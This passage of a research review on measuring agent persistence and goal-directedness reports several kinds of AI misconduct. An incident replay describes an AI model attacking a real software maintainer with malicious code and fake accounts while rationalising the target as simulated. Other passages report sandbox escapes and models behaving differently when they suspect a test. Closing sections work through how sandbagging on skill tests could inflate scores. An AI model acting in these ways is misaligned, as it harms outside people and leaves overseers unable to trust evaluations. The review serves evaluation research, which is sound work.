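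The effect of the same push also depended heavily on where the rule appeared. For gpt-oss-120b, violations rose from 64.9% to 89.7% when the rule was in a document, but only from 12.9% to 15.5% when the user had stated it. In the two-sided model, having the user state the rule would count as raising the item's upper limit, because an agent could then be more persistent without breaking the rule. An annotator who looked only at what the rule required might give both versions the same limits.

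Ge and colleagues add a model score to a harness score, which assumes that a harness raises or lowers every model's score by the same amount and so can't change their order. On ImpasseBench, however, the help tool reversed the order of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-Coder 480B. A persistence scale for agents would therefore need a separate score for each combination of model and harness, or at least an extra term for how the two interact.

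Some researchers measure what changes a tendency without first placing models on a scale. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) varied 12 features of the situation across 11 environments and used regression to estimate how much each affected unsanctioned behaviour in 23 models. The six strategic features and the six non-strategic ones explained about equal amounts of the behaviour. The strategic features were no more or less influential in more capable models.

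## Does behaviour show that an agent is pursuing a goal?

Most of the measures so far test how far an agent pursues the user's goal, on the assumption that it has that goal. But an agent that has to find fifty files and stops at thirty may be aiming for fifty and give up easily, may be aiming only for a respectable number, or may have no goal and just produce the kind of text that usually ends about there. Consistent failure is ambiguous too, because an agent that can't read a map wanders around a maze in much the same way as one that isn't looking for the exit.

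### One behaviour, many goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this ambiguity is general. They split every explanation of behaviour into a reward function, which describes the goal, and a planner, which turns the goal into actions and contains all the agent's skills and biases. With this split, the thirty files have at least four explanations.

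| Goal | Planner |
|---|---|
| Find all fifty files | Searches well but gives up at thirty |
| Do exactly what the agent did | Always picks the best action for the goal |
| Avoid doing what the agent did | Always picks the worst action for the goal |
| None | Produces these actions whatever the goal |

All four explanations predict the same actions. Watching the agent for longer wouldn't distinguish them, because the proof assumes that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either, because the last three rows add very little to a bare description of the behaviour, while the first also needs an account of the agent's weaknesses. This part of the result is less formal, since simplicity depends on the language used to write the explanation.

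An observer therefore has to assume something about how rational the agent is. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026), for example, assumes that agents take nearly the shortest path to their goals, and notes that the early part of a path still fits several explanations. Separate skill tests, like those of Everitt and colleagues, provide evidence about how the agent plans, but only if the agent was trying during the test.

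### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of explanation for the same path. A "device" reacts mechanically to its inputs, and an "agent" acts to reach a goal. If D is the probability that the device explanations together gave to the observed actions, and A is the same for the agent explanations, then

P(agent) = A / (A + D)

This assumes that both kinds of explanation were equally likely at the start. In the test, a triangle moves around a grid containing walls and four balloons. Under the device explanations, each move depends on the previous move and the square in front. Under the agent explanations, the triangle heads for one of the balloons by the best route, with some rate of mistakes. The table shows how surprising each path was under the two kinds of explanation, measured as the negative natural logarithm of its probability, so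 a lower number means a better fit.

| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Going round in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Towards one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The direct path was about 940 times as probable under the agent explanations as under the device explanations. The slow path also counted as goal-seeking, so the method doesn't treat every inefficient route as goalless. Random moves got a 92% probability of coming from a device, although neither kind of explanation predicted them well. A high probability means only that one kind of explanation fits better than the other.

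The path that changed balloons has an agent score of 30.3 in a version that allows goals to change along the way. Without that allowance, the score is 92.1 and the same path looks mechanical. An observer who assumes that goals never change could therefore mistake an agent that switches tasks for one with no goal at all.

The comparison also doesn't measure what happens inside the system. Orseau and colleagues use the example of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program whose network can choose good moves by reaction alone. A mechanical description of that network takes a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts its moves well.

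### How well does a goal predict behaviour?

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, drop the device explanations and compare a goal with pure chance. They first need to know what an agent with that goal would do at different levels of competence. If U(a) is the value that action a is expected to have for the goal, the predicted probability of choosing a is proportional to

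exp(β × U(a))

When β is zero, the predicted agent acts at random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more and more reliably. The score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, uses whichever β predicts the real agent best. For a single decision between n actions,

MEG = average of [ln(predicted probability of the action taken) − ln(1/n)]

For several decisions, the terms are added together. In the simplest example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or right and moves one way or the other.

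| How often the mouse moves towards the cheese | MEG |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 0.19 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

A mouse that always runs away from cheese scores as high as one that always runs to it, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that neither pattern is likely to be an accident, and they suggest adding a minus sign if the two need to be told apart.

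A more serious objection is that the score mixes motivation with ability. Suppose one mouse always goes where it smells cheese, but its nose is wrong one time in five. Another always knows where the cheese is but chooses to go there only four times in five. Both score 0.19. If the evaluator models the decision as a response to what each mouse smelled, the first mouse's score rises to 0.69, so the measure can allow for a limitation that the evaluator knows about and can record. It is much harder to record everything that limits a language model, such as a lapse in planning halfway through a task.

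The experiments have the same difficulty. On a small grid with a cliff, an agent that moved randomly 10% of the time scored 2.4 for the environment's reward, and one that moved randomly half the time scored 0.20. The random moves could equally represent clumsiness or indifference.

The score also depends on the task. When the target grew from one square to four, the score of an agent that played perfectly fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because more courses of action succeeded, which made success weaker evidence of a goal. When a small neural network was used to find the goal that best predicted the same behaviour, the score was 35.4. The agent kept going to the nearest target squares, so a narrower goal than the real one predicted its moves better.

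MacDermott and colleagues warn that a low score can mean the evaluator measured the wrong thing. Scoring a language model on the text it writes would also be pointless, since any system that always responds in the same way can be described as aiming to produce exactly its own output.

### In the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score describes how well an observer's model fits a system, not a property the system has on its own. Some of their arguments are stronger than others.

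One objection to maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is that, in a grid with no cheese, a mouse searching hard for cheese and a mouse strolling about both score 0. The objection is fair if 0 means "no goal", but MEG measures evidence of a goal, and an empty grid provides none. An experimenter can test for the goal by putting the cheese back.

Another difficulty is how specific the goal is. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. An experimenter can distinguish any two of these goals by creating a situation where they lead to different actions. Offering bread, for example, can separate wanting cheese from wanting to stop being hungry. There will always be finer distinctions left to test, so no experiment can single out one exact goal. Evaluators of AI agents often don't need that precision, because the user has stated a goal and they need to know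 whether the agent's behaviour follows it when circumstances change.

Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine two mice competing for the same cheese. Each mouse's best move depends on what it expects of the other, and the calculation soon becomes too large to carry out. This is an obstacle for agents that work alongside people or other agents, but a quantity that is hard to compute need not depend on the observer.

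Rajcic and Søgaard's last argument is aimed at researchers who look for goals inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance, and they conclude that goals are not directly encoded. The experiment supports a weaker conclusion, that the weights contain the information in a form the classifier couldn't extract. A network's weights determine what it does, so if the two tasks need different answers, running each network on both would reveal which one it had learned. One likely reason the classifier failed, which Rajcic and Søgaard stress themselves, is that many different sets of weights can do the same job.

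Every measure still needs choices from the observer. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) makes this point more generally. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees perfectly fits the goal "set the temperature to 20 degrees", so something besides the fit has to decide which goals are meaningful. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this view makes agency a property of the perspective rather than of the system.

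The objection goes too far, because a result can be relative without being arbitrary. Speed is relative to a frame of reference, but two people who use the same frame will get the same speed. Likewise, two evaluators who agree on the candidate goals, the environment and the model of ability will calculate the same MEG. They have to report those choices, because a score means little without them. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful in suitable settings.

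### Changing the maze

Arghal and colleagues, whose tests with keys and doors were described earlier, studied both behaviour and internal activity. They first checked how GPT-OSS-20B's moves varied with difficulty. In the smallest grids, 97.3% of its moves lay on a shortest path to the goal, compared with 78.7% in the largest. The share was 100% in open grids and 66.6% in the densest mazes. An evaluator who had seen only dense mazes might have concluded that the model wasn't pursuing the goal.

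They then mirrored, rotated and transposed the grids, or swapped the start with the goal. These changes don't affect the difficulty, and none made a significant difference to the average result across 300 pairs of grids. This is some evidence against a fixed habit, but comparing averages could miss one. If the original grids had no typical orientation, a habit of drifting right would help in about as many originals as mirror images. A stricter test would check how much the result changed within each pair, in either direction.

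The model did show a bias when two paths were equally short and one contained a useless key: it picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. Its success rate was 71.4%, compared with 75.5% on the same grids without the key. The instructions explained what keys are for, which the model may have reasonably taken as a hint to pick one up. It may instead have been following a habit learned from descriptions of games.

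### What a probe can read

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some fact from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. Researchers train the probe on cases where they know the answer and test it on new ones. Arghal and colleagues trained probes to identify what was in each square of the grid, using activations from just before and just after the model reasoned about its move.

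Before the agent reasoned, the probe identified about 75% of squares correctly. It often marked several neighbouring squares as the goal, but its best guess was on average less than two steps away, even in the largest grids. After the agent reasoned, the probe's accuracy on squares fell to 60%. In contrast, a probe that decoded the upcoming moves got the first one right more often after reasoning (66.5%) than before (41.5%). Longer plans were easier to read before reasoning, but even then the probe got the next five moves all correct only 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would get all five right about 0.1% of the time, though a guesser who knew that paths often continue in a straight line would do better.

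The decoded maps might explain some of the model's mistakes. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded one. Arghal and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model was often pursuing the goal with an imprecise representation of the maze. But if the model were acting on the decoded map, that map should predict its moves better than the real grid does, and it predicted them slightly worse (82.5% compared with about 87%). The decoded map did predict them better when several possible positions were allowed for the model and the goal, but allowing more positions also makes it easier for a move to count as right.

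### Why decodable information need not guide action

The prompt contained the whole grid, so finding the goal's position in the activations may show only that the model had processed the prompt. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) illustrates the problem. Its probes reached an AUROC near 1 when predicting whether an agent would ask a question or act, but for one model family, a simple classifier given only the prompt's content reached 0.93 to 0.99.

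Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that being able to predict a system's future outputs doesn't show that it is planning. A probe could predict many future outputs of a system that counts 0, 2, 4, 6, but counting takes no planning. They therefore count a model as planning only if its internal representation of a future word causes it both to write that word and to choose earlier words that lead up to it. When Qwen-3 14B was about to call someone "an accountant", switching off the features for "accountant" made it less likely to write the preceding "an".

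Arghal and colleagues tried a similar test by replacing the model's activations with those from a grid where the goal or the model's position had moved. Replacing them in a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 runs. Replacing them in every layer did change it, but only when the replacement was made at the text of the grid or just before the answer. This is close to giving the model a different grid or a different answer, so it reveals little about a goal between those two points.

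Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*. They gave Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B lists of small programming jobs, such as checking a list for palindromes, and studied its attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier text to the current position. They could decode the next job from 122 of these heads three tokens before the model began to write it. They then inserted the decoded signal into a program in another language, and in about 87% of cases the model carried out at least a substantial part of the same job there, in different code. When they changed what 250 heads read from the task description, the model switched to the substituted job about 94% of the time.

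In this case, the information did guide the model's actions. The model appears to reread the instructions as it writes, compare them with the code so far, and work out what is left, rather than hold one lasting representation of the job. Whether that counts as having a goal depends on the definition. Sen Sharma and colleagues point out that some philosophical accounts require a single intention that lasts until the work is done, while others allow an agent to retrieve its goal whenever it needs it.

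The signal also lasted while the model wrote each piece of code. The paper calls this persistence, meaning persistence through time, and reports that models of this size don't reliably keep to a goal when something unexpected gets in the way. An agent can therefore have an internal representation that directs its next action and still give up at the first obstacle.

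## Are these tendencies stable properties of a model?

Calling a model persistent implies that it will keep going on other tasks and on other days. In psychology, a trait is a tendency that supports such predictions about a person. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that experiments designed for people assume a subject with beliefs, desires and a continuous sense of self, and that a model may give humanlike answers by a different mechanism. Even if a model differs from people in these ways, a trait can still be useful if evaluators can measure it and it predicts what the model does.

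### What would make persistence a trait?

A persistence score would have to meet three conditions: repeating the test gives about the same result, different tests of persistence rank models similarly, and the score doesn't just measure competence.

Psychologists use "reliability" to mean how closely the results of repeated tests agree. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same word for how consistently an agent succeeds, but a test can be reliable even when the agent isn't. If an agent gives up at random in half its runs, nobody can predict whether it will give up in the next one, but any large set of runs will show it giving up about 50% of the time.

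To estimate reliability, evaluators can split each model's runs into two random halves and calculate r, the correlation between the two halves' scores across models. Since each half has only half the runs, a standard correction gives the reliability of the full test:

reliability = 2r / (1 + r)

If r is 0.6, the reliability is 0.75.

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed checking the other two conditions together by measuring at least two traits with at least two methods. Suppose evaluators score 40 models for persistence and competence, once with an automated test and once by having people rate records of ordinary use. In these invented results, the diagonal shows the reliability of each score and the other cells show correlations between scores.

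| | Persistence (test) | Competence (test) | Persistence (ratings) | Competence (ratings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence (test) | 0.85 | | | |
| Competence (test) | 0.40 | 0.90 | | |
| Persistence (ratings) | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.80 | |
| Competence (ratings) | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.85 |

The two persistence scores correlate at 0.60. Random error limits this correlation to about 0.82 (√(0.85 × 0.80)), so 0.60 is fairly strong agreement. It is also well above the correlations between persistence measured by one method and competence measured by the other (0.25 and 0.20).

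The correlation between tested and rated persistence (0.60) is also higher than the correlations between persistence and competence measured by the same method (0.40 and 0.45). This is the hardest comparison because a shared method can make different traits look alike. For example, people who see an agent succeed may also give it credit for trying hard. If the persistence test instead correlated at 0.60 with competence on the same test and at only 0.40 with rated persistence, it would be a better measure of skill than of persistence in ordinary use. Some correlation between persistence and competence may be genuine, though, as it may be between persistence and intelligence in people.

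### What trait studies have found

Nobody seems to have run this full test on persistence or initiative in AI agents, though researchers have applied Campbell and Fiske's design to language models for other purposes. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) used it on personas, the characters that models play when they stand in for human users. In 99% of 360 tests on one dataset, two ways of measuring the same facet of personality agreed significantly, but only 68% also met both requirements for telling that facet apart from others. On two further datasets, the weakest facets were creative imagination and intellectual curiosity, which are close in meaning. Persistence and conscientiousness could easily be just as hard to tell apart.

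Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, compared a new questionnaire with a standard Big Five personality questionnaire. Both rely on models' self-reports, so agreement between them couldn't show how the models behave. Contreras therefore also had people and language models rate the tested models' responses to separate prompts.

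The closest study of agents looked for traits in what they did. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, analysed 27,803 runs by 80 models in 50 harnesses, covering 12 kinds of task. They measured 318 features of each run, such as how often the agent planned or how often it wrote "we". They then subtracted the average effect of each task and harness, and kept only the features that passed three filters:

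- Two random halves of a model's runs on the same kind of task had to agree, with a reliability of at least 0.7. This left 179 features.
- Differences between models had to carry over from one kind of task to another, with an average correlation of at least 0.3. This left 118.
- The model had to account for at least 10% of the remaining variation between runs. This left 79.

About a third of the features that were repeatable on one kind of task failed to carry over to others. A persistence score from a single benchmark may also fail to carry over to other tasks, however often evaluators repeat the benchmark.

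The 10% threshold may look low, but averaging makes small differences between models easier to detect. If the model accounts for a share c of the variation, the average of n runs has a reliability of

n × c / (1 + (n − 1) × c)

When c is 0.10, this value is 0.10 for one run and 0.77 for thirty. A trait can therefore distinguish models well over many runs even if it barely helps predict what an agent will do in its next run.

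The 79 features reduced to six broader factors, and neither persistence nor initiative was among them. The factors' names can also be misleading. Agents are rated "responsible" for writing words like "we", "please" and "thanks", not for respecting limits. "Planful" agents say what they will do next at almost every step. Planfulness was the only factor with a significant positive correlation with task success (0.38), but newer models were also more planful (0.42), so part of the link may come from newer models being better.

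Zhao and colleagues also compared the factors with models' self-reports. Among the pairs that should have matched, such as planfulness and conscientiousness, no correlation in the expected direction exceeded 0.12. In people, self-reports and behaviour correlate at about 0.30. Asking a model how persistent it is would therefore probably be a poor second way to measure its persistence.

These results are good evidence that some working habits are stable properties of models. For persistence, the closest comparable evidence is that models rank similarly across the Blocksworld tasks, though those tasks need many of the same skills.

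### Model, prompt, harness or product?

Subtracting each harness's average effect doesn't correct for a harness that changes how the models rank, as the help tool did on ImpasseBench. The prompt matters too. A sentence about what the user had authorised could sharply reduce overreach, and graded instructions moved most models along a scale of risk aversion.

A tendency can be stable even if it varies between settings. A model that nearly always hands over a blocked task when it has a help tool, and nearly always carries on when it doesn't, is quite predictable. Averaging the two behaviours into one persistence score would be a mistake, because the score would describe neither situation. Evaluators can avoid this by testing every model in several harnesses with several prompts. If the models rank in the same order throughout, it makes sense to attribute the differences to the models, but if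 the order changes, each score applies only to that combination of model, harness and prompt.

Products that use the same model can also have different safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic offers it to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. An evaluator could measure the same tendency to overreach in both and still expect different amounts of harm, because Fable's safeguards might stop some of the actions.

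### Replaying an incident

An incident in July 2026 led to an unusually detailed study of whether one model's behaviour was a stable tendency. In a cybersecurity exercise, UK AISI had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had access to the real internet and ran without Anthropic's safeguards for generally available models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the most severe case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

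During the exercise, the model had described its targets as "personas", as if they were part of the simulation. If it had really believed this, evidence to the contrary should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the run from just before the model submitted the code. They gave the model a summary of its earlier work, as harnesses commonly do in long runs, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, or that the internet was real. The model could then continue for up to 50 turns, while another program simulated the results of its actions.

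The added information didn't lower the attack rate. Even with all 16 additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run. But when the researchers separately asked the model about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise, about four additions were enough for most of its answers to state that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope.

An explicit prohibition worked much better than the facts alone. When the summary also included a section instructing the model not to attack, the model attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12%, with a 95% interval from roughly 3% to 31%). That rate is still alarming for a direct order, but the drop suggests that the model hadn't treated harm to a real person as a reason to stop, even though it could recognise the harm and usually obeyed the instruction.

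Six of the seven models compared, all except Claude Opus 5.5, often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm. The size of this gap between what the models said and did depends on the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5).

A separate question also raises an issue that the model may not consider on its own in the middle of a task. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm. In the other runs, the model may never have applied a judgement that it could easily have made.

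Järviniemi and colleagues favour another explanation for Mythos 5, which they call motivated reasoning. The model often gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human programmers use such files too. Mythos 5 gave more of these reasons than less capable Claude models, so lack of skill is an unlikely cause. All the bad reasons supported the conclusion that let the work continue, and the model called the maintainer simulated more often as the task went on.

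It is suggestive that the agent's errors all favored the conclusion that the maintainer was not a person, but the maintainer was a person, so any false conclusion on this question had to be that one. A stronger test would include cases where the agent could continue only if the target were real. If the agent then gave bad reasons for believing the target was real, its reasons would clearly depend on which conclusion let it continue.

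### The same low rate for different reasons

To test whether the incident was a one-off, Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises, each with a stated target and a summary of failed attempts at the start. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main explanation in its reasoning when it didn't go through with an attack.

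| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
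| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Mythos 5's rate is good evidence of a tendency rather than one unlucky run, at least in cybersecurity exercises. But the tendency didn't last into the next version, so a trait measured in one model may not apply to its successor.

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but probably for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong, while GPT-5.5 mostly expected it to fail. If GPT-5.5 became more capable without any other change, its attack rate might rise, so a lack of skill can make an agent look restrained. The stated reasons come from the models themselves and often overlap, so Järviniemi and colleagues treat them as only indicative.

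### When a model suspects a test

A test score predicts how a model will ordinarily behave only if the model behaves the same way during the test. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested, can raise or lower the score. A model may act more freely if it thinks its surroundings are simulated, because it expects no real damage, or more carefully if it thinks somebody is checking its restraint. A model that suspects a test of diligence might also keep working for longer than it would for a user.

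In the 100 exercises, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% may overstate what it would do on the real internet. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, though it identified one 45% of the time when asked afterwards. Later Claude models suspected such a test much more often and attacked much less. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether those models are less inclined to attack or better at recognising the test.

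The same doubt applies to Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. Anthropic tested it in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an environment meant to contain an agent). Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model used files or login details from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Suspicion of being tested also appeared in its output more often than in that of other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

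A simple calculation shows how much suspicion it would take to explain the whole improvement. Let s be the share of scenarios in which the model suspects a test, and assume that it never breaks out when it does. Then

rate when unsuspecting = observed rate / (1 − s)

If s were 43%, the unsuspecting rate would be 5.4%, still far below 39%. For the unsuspecting rate to have stayed at 39%, s would have to be about 92%.

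The real value of s in these sandbox tests is unclear. The 43% figure comes from different tests, Anthropic's automated audits, and is the share of transcripts in which a judge linked signs of test awareness inside the model to a concrete choice it made. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a separate AISI test in which a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Considering the possibility may not change what a model does, so this figure doesn't show that the improvement is an illusion either.

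cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic published how often the model suspected it was being tested but gave little or no estimate of how that suspicion changed its actions. Comparing suspicious runs with unsuspicious ones isn't enough to measure this effect, because the scenarios that arouse suspicion may also be the most tempting. A better experiment would keep the task the same and vary only the signs of a test. Starting from real sessions, as the Continuation Audits do, also helps by removing some of those signs.

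### Deliberate underperformance

A model might also hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. This is a particular problem for measures that divide by ability. In the block-stacking example, Agent P built towers of 17.9 centimetres and had a goal-directedness score of 0.50. If it deliberately measured badly in the skill test, so that evaluators thought it could build only to 17.9 centimetres, its score would be 1.00 without any extra effort on the real task. Underperforming further in that test would push the score above 1 and reveal the deception, but underperforming by less would leave no such sign.

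Recovery rates have a similar weakness. UndoBench counts only tasks that the agent completed in their fault-free version. Suppose an agent completes 80 of these and recovers in 40 of them when there is a fault, a rate of 50%. If it deliberately failed the fault-free version of 30 tasks in which it wouldn't have recovered, those tasks would no longer count, and its rate would rise to 40 out of 50, or 80%. Failing fault-free runs at random would leave the recovery rate about the same but make the agent look less competent.

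An open refusal is much easier to classify because the evaluator can see it in the record. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. They found no confirmed sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 often refused to take part. Counting those refusals as failures would understate the models' competence.

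Hidden underperformance leaves no such record. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* describes a test of ten ways to detect it in an auditing game, where investigators look for a problem that others have planted. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes among its limitations that models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes. Some measures of persistence, such as the number of calls an agent makes after it has enough evidence that it is stuck, don't need an estimate of ability. Sandbagging on a skill test can't distort these measures, though a model that recognises that it is being tested can still change how long it carries on.
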